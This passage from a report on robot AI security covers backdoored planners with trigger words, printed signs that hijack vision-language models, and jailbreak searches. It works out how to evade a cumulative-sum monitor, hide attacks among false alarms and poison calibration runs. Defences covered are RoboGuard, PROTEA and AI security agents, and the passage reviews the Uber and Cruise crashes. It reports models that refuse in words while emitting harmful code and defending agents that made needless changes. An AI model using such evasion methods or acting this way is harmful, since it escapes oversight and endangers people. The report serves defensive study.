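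The tampered planners almost never produced harmful steps without a trigger word. Their average success on six simulated household tasks was slightly higher than that of planners trained on clean data. Results for single tasks differed much more. With one model, success at working on a computer fell from 97% to 62%, while success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%. Two training runs on clean data might differ as much, so an owner could easily miss the tampering.

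Attackers also have to avoid false alarms, in which words other than the chosen triggers set off the harmful plan. When the researchers planted ten trigger words chosen by hand, unrelated words in the same position set off the plan up to 71.6% of the time. A robot that threatened people this often would soon be returned to its manufacturer. Choosing the triggers with an automatic search reduced the rate to 2.5%.

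A physical mobile robot arm followed one of the harmful plans with a toy knife and a toy hand. Al Nahian and colleagues present this as a demonstration and do not report the number of trials. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that the team also developed a defence that might catch such a plan before the robot acts on it.

### CHAI: a printed sign

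Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, attacked robots by putting text in front of their cameras. They assume an attacker who can query the model but can't see inside it, and who knows the robot's task and the standing instructions its maker gave the model. The attacker may have to get those instructions from a leak. A program searches for wording and colours that work on many different pictures of a scene.

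Success meant that the model gave the decision the attacker wanted. Burbano and colleagues also measured how often this happened without a sign, which makes their results easier to interpret than most. These are the rates for simulated or recorded pictures that the search had not used:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
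| Finding a particular car from a drone | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving decisions | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, made the wrong driving decision in a third of cases without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made fewer wrong decisions without a sign but was easier to mislead with one, perhaps because it reads text better. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may resist such signs, but this result is a reason not to assume that more capable models are safer.

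In a flight simulator, a drone always chose a clear roof over one covered in debris. When the debris-covered roof had a sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The researchers then tested printed signs with a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o wrongly decided to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with one beside the route. For InternVL, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. These figures come from photographs taken under varied conditions, so they appear to count wrong decisions, not collisions. In one example, GPT-4o's answer mentioned the risk of a crash but still recommended driving on because of the sign.

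The attack doesn't change the model, so removing the sign restores normal behaviour. Making robots ignore all text as a defence would cause other failures, because a driverless car has to obey a road worker with a temporary sign.

At a security conference in Taiwan, VicOne used a leaflet to make a robot dog throw a punch instead of drawing a heart with its front legs. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reports that VicOne had trained the dog's model itself, but doesn't give the number of trials. The demonstration makes the idea easy to understand but provides little evidence about robots on sale.

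Text in a robot's surroundings can also stop it from working. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) includes attacks of this kind, and *AuthGuard-R* describes false but plausible warnings that have the same effect. A competitor may therefore be able to halt work in a warehouse with just a convincing fake safety notice.

### What each kind of access costs the attacker

| Attack | Attacker's access | What counted as success | Simulation | Hardware |
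|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPAIR | From queries only to full knowledge, depending on the robot | A harmful response the robot could act on | 100% | 100% on two robots |
| ANNIE | Full knowledge of the model, control of its images | A broken distance, speed or contact limit | 58% on average | 4 of 10 trials |
| GoBA | Extra training demonstrations | The robot completes the attacker's task | 97% and 58% | None in the main results |
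| MuTRAP | Control of the planner's tuning or its data | Harmful steps in the written plan | 97 to 100% | One demonstration |
| CHAI | Queries, and a sign in the robot's view | The model makes the attacker's chosen decision | 51 to 91% | 42 to 93% |

An attacker who only needs to query the model can tolerate the most failures. If the robot uses a commercial model that anyone can rent, he can test hundreds of signs at home for a small fee per query, without the robot's owner ever knowing. The company that runs the model might notice and close his account, but he can open another. Burbano and colleagues tried only ten phrases per task to save queries, so an attacker who tries more might do better.

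An attack that works in rehearsal can still fail in the street. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each picture of a landing site, the signs worked 84% of the time on those pictures but only 48% on new ones. Signs designed for many pictures at once kept a success rate of about 71%. A passer-by may also read the sign or see who put it up.

An attacker with full knowledge of the model can search more efficiently, by calculating which change to make instead of guessing. That knowledge may be easy to get, since many robot makers build on models that anyone can download. A maker can reduce the attacker's advantage by retraining such a model and keeping the result secret, and the drop from 50% to 10% in the ANNIE test suggests that this could matter a great deal. Even an attacker with full knowledge needs a way to change the images while the robot is working.

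Tampering with training requires more preparation and allows fewer attempts. Attackers can practice on their own copy of a model, but they can't make a robot company use their data, and they may wait months to learn whether it has. If the company does use the data, every robot it trains on it may respond to the same trigger, so the attackers don't have to search for another.

The defender has a good chance of catching GoBA before that happens. In a tenth of the training videos, the robot visibly deviates from its instruction. A reviewer who watches 30 videos at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one tampered video. An attacker could tamper with fewer videos or make the deviations subtler, but either change might weaken the backdoor.

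These experiments support the premise that attempts take little effort, but mainly for jailbreaks and signs. An attacker can now cause some failures with almost no effort in robots that run on models, but still has to get near the victim's robot.

### A harmful plan is not yet an injury

The success rates in the table measure different events, only some of which involve movement. MuTRAP's near-perfect rates are for written plans. To carry one out, the robot must find the knife, grip it properly and reach the hand before the person moves away. GoBA's results on OpenVLA show how execution can fail, since the robot often went for the right box but didn't finish the task. A robot that fails to grip a knife properly could also hurt someone in a way the attacker didn't plan.

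*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* describes models that refuse a harmful request in words while producing the code to carry it out. *AuthGuard-R* cites work in which harmless-sounding instructions have an unsafe physical effect. A tester who reads only the robot's answers would miss both problems.

Robots also fail when no one is attacking them. According to *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), OpenVLA completes only 53.7% of one set of long tasks under normal conditions. If a study counts every failed task as a successful attack, an attack that does nothing would appear to succeed on about 46% of that set. The paper avoids this problem by testing attacks only on tasks that the robot could already do.

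Even when the error rate for single decisions is measured correctly, the chance of a crash also depends on how the vehicle acts on a series of decisions. Suppose a vehicle consults its model five times while approaching an obstacle, and a sign causes the wrong answer 54% of the time, independently each time. The attack succeeds about 98% of the time if one wrong answer is enough to cause a crash, but only about 5% of the time if one correct answer makes the vehicle stop and stay stopped. Successive pictures look alike, so the errors wouldn't be independent and the real figures would be closer together, but the vehicle's design would still matter as much as the model.

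The laboratory tests also left out many of the factors that affect how likely an injury is. MuTRAP used a toy hand that couldn't pull away and a toy knife that couldn't cut. Burbano and colleagues made sure nobody was present during their vehicle experiment. ANNIE, MuTRAP and CHAI don't report how their attacks fared against a separate safety circuit in the hardware tests. In the vehicle experiment, such a circuit could have been a simple distance sensor wired to the brakes, which could have prevented a collision whatever the model decided.

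These choices were reasonable, since researchers should not test a knife attack on a volunteer. As a result, the experiments show that attackers can corrupt a robot's decisions, but not how often this would injure anyone.

### The knife and the apple

A simple safety circuit can't reliably prevent injuries if the model is left vulnerable, because the circuit can't tell a knife used on food from one used on a hand. Barez makes the same point about a kettle, which the robot tilts the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

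This objection is right about limits on force and speed, because a robot that presses hard enough to slice an apple can also cut skin, even when it moves slowly. It is less convincing about distance, because a circuit can keep the blade away from people by detecting where they are, without any information about the knife's purpose. The no-go zones that Barez proposes would work this way.

Such zones work well in a factory, where a scanner can stop the arm as soon as anyone comes close. In a kitchen, somebody may be holding the apple. The robot would then stop whenever a person tried to help, and the owner would be tempted to switch the protection off. A robot that feeds or washes a patient can't keep its distance. Those jobs require a check on whether each movement is safe for that particular person. If another AI model does the checking, an attacker may be able to manipulate it too.

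Designers can avoid part of the problem by changing the tool. If the robot puts apples into a slicer with an enclosed blade, neither a trigger word nor a printed sign can make it cut someone with that blade, and the safety circuit doesn't have to distinguish safe cuts from dangerous ones. Designers have no equally simple change for a robot that must lift a patient out of bed.

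## Trials of detectors and guards

A robot needs a separate monitor to detect when it is about to do harm if a poster can mislead its model and its safety circuit can't distinguish an apple from a hand. Some monitors track the robot's movements, while others check its plans before it acts. The newest are AI security agents that try to stop intruders on the robot's computer.

Anyone choosing a detector or guard needs to know what share of attacks it catches, how many false alarms it raises per hour or per task, how long it takes to react, and what the robot does after an alarm. Even a monitor that catches every attack is no use on a fast arm if it takes ten seconds to react, and it could be worse than no monitor on a humanoid that falls over at every alarm. Researchers nearly always publish the share of attacks caught, but they often leave out some of the other information.

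### Comparing predicted and measured motion

A robot's motion follows the laws of physics, so software can predict it. For example, it can use the wheel speed to calculate how far the robot should travel in one second. A monitor can then subtract the predicted position from the measured one to get the residual, r. A large residual may mean that someone has forged a sensor reading or a command, or only that the floor is wet.

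The simplest monitor raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a limit. A better one keeps a cumulative sum, which for residuals is

S = max(0, S + |r| − d)

Here |r| is the size of the residual and d is an allowance for normal error. The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, then resets S to zero.

Suppose a monitor on a warehouse robot checks the robot's position once a second, with d set to 2 millimetres and the threshold to 30. A fault that causes a residual of 5 millimetres at every check raises S by 3 millimetres a second, so S passes the threshold and triggers the alarm after 11 seconds.

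An attacker who knows d can avoid the alarm forever. If sensor noise is ignored, he can forge position readings that each differ from the prediction by exactly 2 millimetres, so |r| − d is zero and S never rises. The monitor bases each prediction on the previous reading, which was already false, so the errors add up. After five minutes, the robot is 60 centimetres from the position its software calculates, which may be enough to put it in a worker's path.

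The attacker can also begin with one jump of 32 millimetres, which brings S to exactly 30 without passing the threshold. This adds only 3 centimetres to the total, so lowering the threshold would barely hinder him. Lowering d would slow him down, but ordinary wheel slip would then accumulate and cause false alarms. A monitor that judges each residual separately performs worse. With a limit of 10 millimetres, it lets the attacker shift the robot by 3 metres in the same five minutes.

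Researchers tried physics-based monitors on drones and surgical robots in the second half of the 2010s, but one of the most useful ways to evaluate such monitors comes from a water plant.

### The damage an undetected attacker can do

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a room-sized water purification plant. One of its pumps adds acid when a sensor reports a pH above 7.05 and stops when the pH falls below 6.95. If the pH drops below 5, the acid damages filters and pipes.

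When the researchers forged a high pH reading to keep the pump running, both kinds of monitor raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore its "off" command and falsely report that it had stopped, only the accumulating monitor detected the attack. That monitor also detected every random attack they tried, so they could have reported a 100% detection rate.

They didn't trust that figure, because an attacker who knows the monitor can design an attack that stays just below its threshold. If the defender lowers the threshold, the attacker adjusts the attack to match, so every monitor's detection rate against him is 0%.

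Urbina and colleagues therefore propose measuring two things at each threshold: the average time between false alarms and the greatest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time. A better monitor allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. They use the time between false alarms because a false alarm rate per decision can mislead, as it did with the imaginary fleet.

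In the pH test, when the detector used a simple linear model of the plant, an attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without raising an alarm. With the most detailed model, the attacker needed more than five minutes. Given enough time, the attacker could succeed against any of the models, and even these delays required accepting a false alarm every few minutes.

The results for a water tank were better. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, so that the tank would overflow before the controller closed the valve. A monitor that judged each reading separately could prevent this only by raising very many false alarms. The accumulating monitor prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The researchers estimated this rate from eight hours of normal operation, and therefore from only about three false alarms.

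They found this rate tolerable for a water plant, but it would be too high for a robot fleet. A thousand robots that each work eight hours a day would have about 2,800 false alarms a day, almost as many as the imaginary fleet had at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 decisions. At that fleet's costs, the monitor would pay for itself only if each robot ran for about 292 hours between false alarms, about 100 times as long as it would at the water plant's rate.

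A maker could also report how far an undetected attacker can shift a robot each second and compare this with the robot's distance from people. An attacker limited to 2 millimetres a second needs minutes to do harm, which gives the defender time to respond. If the robot checks its position against a fixed mark on the floor once a minute, and the attacker can't forge that check, the attacker can never shift the robot more than about 12 centimetres.

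Testing a monitor properly takes more than one kind of experiment. Data from a working plant give the most reliable count of false alarms, but researchers can't attack a working plant. Simulations allow any attack but produce less realistic false alarms. A test plant falls between the two, but some attacks can damage it. Urbina and colleagues tried hidden attacks on water pumps only in simulation, because hiding them would have required switching the pumps on and off rapidly, which would have damaged the equipment.

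### Hiding among the false alarms

An attacker can set off alarms and still go unnoticed. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that cause no alarms from "hidden attacks", which cause alarms exactly as often as normal operation does. If a monitor usually raises a false alarm every 170 minutes, an attacker can set one off about as often, and each time alter the sensor readings by more than would be possible without an alarm. The alarm log will still look normal. Frequent false alarms therefore waste the operator's time and also give an attacker more chances to make these larger changes.

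Defenders can respond by adding small random changes, called a watermark, to the robot's commands and checking that the sensors show matching changes. An attacker who replays old readings doesn't know the changes and can't imitate their effects. But *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) points out that a watermark strong enough to be reliable may make control unacceptably poor, especially where safety depends on good control. A humanoid that is constantly correcting its balance can tolerate less variation than a wheeled robot, which can vary its speed slightly without much trouble.

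### Setting a threshold from past runs

Engineers can score how unusual or uncertain a robot's behaviour looks at each moment of a run, and use past runs to decide which scores should set off an alarm. This is useful for robots with VLA models because no simple equation predicts how they should do a task such as picking up a cup. Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold with a guarantee about one kind of error.

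The engineer records n successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a new run at or below α, he sets the threshold at the score in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 normal runs and a target false-alarm rate of α = 5%, the alarm threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If the next normal run resembles the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It sets off an alarm only if it lands in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. The engineer doesn't need to know anything else about how the scores vary.

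Stricter limits on false alarms require far more data. To promise at most one false alarm in 10,000 runs, an engineer needs at least 9,999 successful runs. At ten minutes a run, that would take one robot almost ten weeks of non-stop work.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A monitor that ignored the robot and produced random numbers would meet the same 5% limit but would catch only about 5% of failures. Engineers can instead limit missed failures by calibrating on failed runs, but they then lose the guarantee on false alarms. To limit missed attacks, they would need recordings of the attacks they expect.

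Since 2025, researchers have used this kind of calibration in failure detectors for VLA models. The score may come from the model's internal values, or from how much its proposed movements vary when it processes the same scene several times. These scores can show that a robot is about to drop a cup, but they may show much less about a robot with a GoBA backdoor, because it has learned to move the attacker's box as smoothly as it does its normal work.

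The guarantee of false alarms in no more than 5% of runs assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones, and an attacker can make sure that they don't. He can stop the robot by shining a flashing light into its camera, which pushes the detector's score above the threshold in every run. He can also hide an attack by searching for camera images that mislead the robot while keeping the score low.

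An attacker can also tamper with the recorded runs. If he adds five fake runs with enormous scores to the 99 real ones, the formula sets the threshold at the 100th of 104 scores, the lowest fake score. No ordinary attack will score that high, so the alarm will probably never sound, even though fewer than 5% of the runs were fake. The maker can reduce this risk by recording every calibration run itself, but it still has to recalibrate after innocent changes, such as new lamps in the warehouse or an update to the model.

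### RoboGuard: constraints from a model that never hears the request

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The same five researchers developed RoboGuard and RoboPAIR, the automatic jailbreak search it defends against.

The maker gives RoboGuard a description of the robot and a few general rules, such as not to harm anyone. While the robot works, a language model applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes specific constraints, such as not driving into the spot where a person is standing. This model doesn't receive the user's request, so a jailbreak can't target it directly. An ordinary program then checks the robot's plan against the constraints and, if the plan breaks one, substitutes a plan that satisfies them all. The researchers prove that this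 last step always works, so the guard fails only when the language model writes the wrong constraints or omits one.

The trials covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone. Each attack method had 210 trials in simulation. RoboPAIR's prompts led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without the guard and 2.3% with it. When RoboPAIR also had access to the map and the guard's constraints and could adapt to them, it succeeded in 5.2% of trials. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR's prompts always worked without the guard and never worked with it. That test used only 35 harmful requests, so the true success rate with the guard could still be as high as 8%.

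Each adaptive search took only 15 queries, so an attacker can keep trying. If searches were independent and each had a 5.2% chance of success, 50 of them would give about a 93% chance of at least one success. But the guard's mistakes were not random. Some came from objects with more than one use, such as a hammer, which can also be a weapon. An attacker may therefore fail every time with one request and succeed quickly with another.

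RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks, but with so few tests, it might still refuse up to about a quarter of such tasks. The tasks were also easy, such as finding an object or inspecting a harmless area. A request to fetch a hammer and hang a picture would have better tested whether the guard is too strict.

The researchers report how many tokens and queries the guard uses, but not how many seconds of delay it adds. One check takes a single query and about 4,300 tokens, compared with 20,000 to 53,000 tokens for an adaptive attack. They argue that this difference puts an extra burden on attackers. But the guard has to check every plan, while the attacker can stop after one success. By the ninth plan, the guard has used more tokens than the attacker who knew everything about it. Removing the model's step-by-step reasoning could make the guard faster, but in one set of tests this raised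 the rate of unsafe plans from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also depends on the robot's map. In one demonstration, the map was empty at first, so the guard let the robot explore. When the robot detected a person, the guard added a constraint and prevented a collision. An attacker who used the kind of access that ANNIE requires to erase the person from the camera images could stop the guard from adding that constraint.

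### PROTEA: harm spread over many steps

In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can recognise harmful robot plans whose individual steps may seem harmless. For example, a robot that pours detergent into a glass may be about to clean something, but if it later pours the detergent into the coffee maker, it may poison someone. Some of the team had also worked on MuTRAP, the attack that plants trigger words in a robot's planner.

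Researchers took 750 harmless plans from a household simulator and created harmful versions by inserting steps from 91 acts of sabotage. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The researchers then had six language models judge the plans in several ways.

Some models did well when they read the whole plan at once. Grok-3-mini caught 95.5% of the harmful plans, and 92.9% of its alarms were correct. Phi-4's alarms were nearly as reliable, but it caught only about half of the harmful plans. Removing irrelevant objects from the room description helped the weaker models catch more harmful plans.

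In the full version of PROTEA, the model judges one step at a time, and a second query updates a record of where everything is. This also helped the weaker models, but it made the stronger ones raise many more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were correct fell to 68.9%, while the share of harmful plans caught hardly changed. The stronger models flagged robots for walking up to a bin, switching a light back on or throwing away clean towels.

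Altaweel and colleagues don't give the share of safe plans that a model wrongly flagged. Their figures imply that for every 100 harmful plans in the test, Grok-3-mini wrongly flagged about 7 safe ones when it read whole plans and about 43 when it checked them one step at a time. If the test had contained equal numbers of safe and harmful plans, these would be 7% and 43% of the safe ones. A household robot with 20 safe tasks a day would then refuse one or two with the whole-plan check, and eight or nine with the step-by-step check.

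The alarms would be much less reliable at a realistic rate of harmful plans than they were in the test. If one plan in 10,000 were harmful, only about one in 765 alarms would be correct, even with the whole-plan check.

The step-by-step check needs about two queries per step, or 40 for a 20-step plan, but the researchers don't report how long this takes. After an alarm, the robot stops and makes a new plan with extra constraints. If it has already done the earlier steps, it may leave a glass of detergent on the kitchen table. Checking the whole plan before the robot starts avoids this problem, and with the stronger models it also causes fewer false alarms.

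The researchers showed that a harmful plan from their collection could work by running it on a real robot arm, which threw someone's medicine into the bin. They don't report how many harmful plans PROTEA stopped on that robot.

### Twenty-three contests between AI agents

RoboGuard and PROTEA check what a robot is about to do. An AI security agent can try to keep attackers out by repairing flaws and blocking intruders while the robot runs.

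In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI agents in 23 contests on Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. Each contest had two teams with identical, deliberately vulnerable Linux computers. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's computer and one to defend its own, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. The attacking agent started with only the target's network address, while the defending agent had full administrator access. The agents had 15 minutes in each contest.

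The defending agent patched at least one flaw in 25 of the 46 team entries (54.3%), and the attacking agent gained access in 13 (28.3%). Mayoral-Vilches later described the 54.3% as the share of flaws patched, but that share is unknown because the site doesn't publish a list of each computer's flaws.

The defenders' lead disappeared when successful defence was defined more strictly. Only 11 entries (23.9%) patched a flaw and kept every service fully available, and only 7 (15.2%) achieved complete defence by also suffering no break-in. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but with so few contests, the sides may still have differed. The attackers' true lead over complete defence could be almost 30 percentage points, or the defenders could be slightly ahead.

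The strictest measure also understates how well the defenders did. Attackers failed to break into 33 of the 46 computers, but 26 of these did not count as fully defended because the defender had patched nothing or a service had gone down at some point.

For robots, how the defenders lost matters more than the percentages. Eleven contests had a winner, but attackers won only three of them by capturing the target files. The other eight went to the team that kept its services running better. In one contest, both defenders patched a flaw and neither computer was broken into, yet the teams scored 0 and 50 out of 200 for availability. The defending agents often changed settings that were fine, and people had to redirect the agents.

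Needless changes of this kind are much like false alarms. If one takes down a service on a practice server, the team loses some points, but on a walking humanoid that service could be the motion controller, and the robot could fall.

The contests also favored the defenders, who had full access to a computer and could repair it immediately, without the safety checks that a robot's software may need. The attackers had only 15 minutes, while real attackers can take months. The people who ran the contests also develop the agent.

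### A defended humanoid and a defended mower

Mayoral-Vilches offers a July 2026 trial on robots as support for continuous defence by AI agents. An agent attacked a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Hookii lawnmower, first unprotected and then protected by his company's Robot Immune System. The system combines a firewall, stricter settings and activity logs with an AI defender that runs all the time.

The attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives on the humanoid without protection and 14% with it. On the mower, its success rate fell from 75% to 8%. With protection, it never gained full control of either robot's computer or reached any function that affects safety.

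These reductions are large but hard to interpret. Mayoral-Vilches is the paper's only author and works for the vendor. He does not report the number of runs or a false-alarm rate. He reports that the defender noticed the intrusion within 8 seconds on the humanoid and 12 seconds on the mower, but labels these timings "illustrative". He says the mower has 38 flaws, whereas the March 2026 study lists 9 for the mower and 38 for all three robots it examined.

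He also doesn't separate the AI defender's contribution from that of ordinary protections. Part of the mower's defence was closing a debugging service that required no login, which the manufacturer could have done at the factory without AI. To find out what the defender adds, he would have to repeat the attack on a robot with only the firewall and stricter settings. On the humanoid, the defender replaced encryption keys that the whole fleet shared. That should keep out an attacker who knows the old keys, but the owner's phone may also need the new ones, and he doesn't report whether the phone still worked with the robot.

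The results also depend heavily on the configuration. He cites another study from his company in which defending agents reduced attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55%.

Mayoral-Vilches writes that the protected machine "keeps operating", but according to his table of results only the humanoid did, while the defence halted the mower. Halting is sensible for a mower, which endangers nobody once its blades have stopped, but it would suit an attacker who only wants the mower to stop. The trial doesn't show how the humanoid would behave if the defender blocked a message mid-step.

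The missing false-alarm rate matters a lot for a product that inspects traffic inside a robot. If the product checked 1,000 messages a second and wrongly blocked one in a million, it would interfere with the robot 3.6 times an hour. Mayoral-Vilches reports that each inspection takes less than 100 microseconds, which is fast enough for most purposes but doesn't show how often the product blocks legitimate messages.

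### The cheapest missing number

Put side by side, the trials have different gaps.

| Defence | Attacks | False alarms | Delay | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating monitor on a water tank | Missed by design, but no overflow | One every 170 minutes | Does not apply to undetected attacks | Not part of the measure |
| RoboGuard | Unsafe plans cut from 92% to 2%, or to 5% against the best-informed attacker | None in ten safe tasks | Not given in seconds | Substitutes a safe plan |
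| PROTEA with Grok-3-mini | About 95% caught | No rate per safe plan | Not given | Halts and plans again |
| Defending agents in the contests | At least one flaw patched in 25 of 46 entries | Not counted | Not given | Services stayed fully available in 11 of those 25 |
| Robot Immune System | Attacker's success cut from 79% to 14% and from 75% to 8% | Not given | Under 8 and 12 seconds, "illustrative" | Humanoid kept running, mower halted |

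False-alarm counts are the easiest of these gaps to fill, because testers don't need to stage an attack. They only have to leave the defence switched on while the robot does its normal work. By the rule of three, about 876 hours without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the robot averages at least 292 hours between false alarms, the break-even point for the imaginary fleet. Ten robots working eight hours a day would reach 876 hours in 11 days.

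## Deployed machines: needless stops and missed dangers

Researchers seldom count false alarms in the laboratory, but deployed machines have both stopped needlessly and missed dangers in public. The best evidence concerns cars, because officials investigate when a car kills someone but usually don't when a vacuum cleaner malfunctions.

### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash was an ordinary failure, not an attack. The car was a Volvo running software that Uber was still developing, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport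 accidents. It blames the employee, whose phone was streaming a television show, and Uber's poor safety management.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at about 44 mph. But the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and at each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software registered her as fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact.

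Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for any situation that required very hard braking. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a way around it. The employee also had a chance to take over, but the software gave no warning that the pause had begun. Uber told the investigators it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger.

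When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber allowed the software to brake hard only if this would avoid the collision completely, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

A simple calculation shows how much the pause mattered. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. It must therefore start braking at least

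v / 2a

seconds before it would otherwise hit something. At 43 mph and Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, that is about 1.4 seconds. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could not have stopped in time even without the pause. If the brakes had taken full effect at once, though, it would have hit her at about 17 mph.

Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase. With that limit, the car would still have been travelling at roughly 30 mph, so removing the pause alone might not have saved her. These estimates ignore her movement, and a few more tenths of a second might have let her walk clear.

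Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. A car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, but these figures don't show how many of the 25 followed a needless stop.

The pause made sense only if a person reliably caught what the software missed. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the employee looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 23 times. A police officer later drove the same car slowly towards a colleague in dark clothes and could see her from 637 feet away. At its speed before the crash, the car would have covered that distance in about ten seconds. The officer knew what to look for, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive employee would probably have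 had time to react. It calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. People stop watching a machine when they rarely have to step in, much as they stop believing alarms that are usually false.

### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

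Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results can't be read as her real chance of escaping unhurt, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about the highest speed at which the system was designed to react to pedestrians.

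Uber's engineers took about nine months to resolve the conflict that had been the reason for switching off an independent safeguard. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing, they had moved their radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority.

Uber also removed the one-second pause and let the brakes build up force four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, but this doesn't show that the pause had been unnecessary, because Uber was now testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters. At that speed a car needs only about 0.8 seconds of warning, compared with 1.4 seconds at 45 mph, so the software can wait longer before it has to brake.

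Better detection probably helped more than any change to the braking rules. Uber's updated software kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it allowed for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact. With that much time, the car can brake gently, so braking by mistake does far less harm.

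### San Francisco, 2023: a car that should have stayed put

Five years after the car in Tempe failed to stop, a car in San Francisco stopped and then moved again with a woman underneath it.

The car was a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. On 2 October 2023 another vehicle hit the woman in the next lane, about one car length ahead, and threw her into the robotaxi's path, according to Carrier Management (2024). The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and the car began to pull over, Fortune (2024) reports, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her, though she survived.

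The engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors in the robotaxi's own software, none caused by an attacker. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong.

Pulling over after a minor crash is normally sensible, since a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks other vehicles and may be hit from behind. Cruise's software treated pulling over as the safe response. But with a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still, and the car's sensors had just failed to show whether anyone was there.

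The stopping rule suggests how cautious the car should have been. The AI Incident Database reports that Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Suppose dragging someone costs $10 million and staying stopped in the lane needlessly costs $1,000. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below one in 10,000. A car that has just hit something it can't identify is unlikely to be that certain. The total cost was also higher than the settlement, because Cruise had to halt its operations.

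Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software. Krisher (2023), of the Associated Press, reports that the updated cars would remain stationary in similar cases. More cars will therefore block traffic after harmless bumps, but that is much less harmful than what the change prevents.

Fortune reports that Cruise's early messages to some regulators said that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but left out the dragging. According to Cruise's own summary of an outside review, the law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead. Staff had played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. If regulators can miss the dragging in a case of severe injury, they will hear even less about stops that hurt nobody.

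### Trucks that brake for shadows

Cars and trucks with human drivers also stop needlessly. Many have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent crash and the driver doesn't react. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that truckers have complained of false activations set off by overpass shadows or by guardrails on curves. In May 2023 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in their lane. The complaints describe a malfunction, not an attack, and the investigation was still active in November 2026.

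Land Line is the magazine of a truckers' association that has criticised the technology, so it has a reason to publicise such cases. But the association's argument about trucks is plausible. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, and the liquid in a tanker moves when the driver brakes, so the same false alarm may do much more harm in one vehicle than in another.

Eighteen complaints can't show how common needless braking is. They would represent about 900 stops if one driver in 50 complains, and about 9,000 if one in 500 does. Even with a complete count, comparing the trucks with other vehicles would require dividing by the distance driven. Investigators usually start with a complaint or an injury, so they miss most of the stops that only annoyed someone.

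### A rule that tests for both errors

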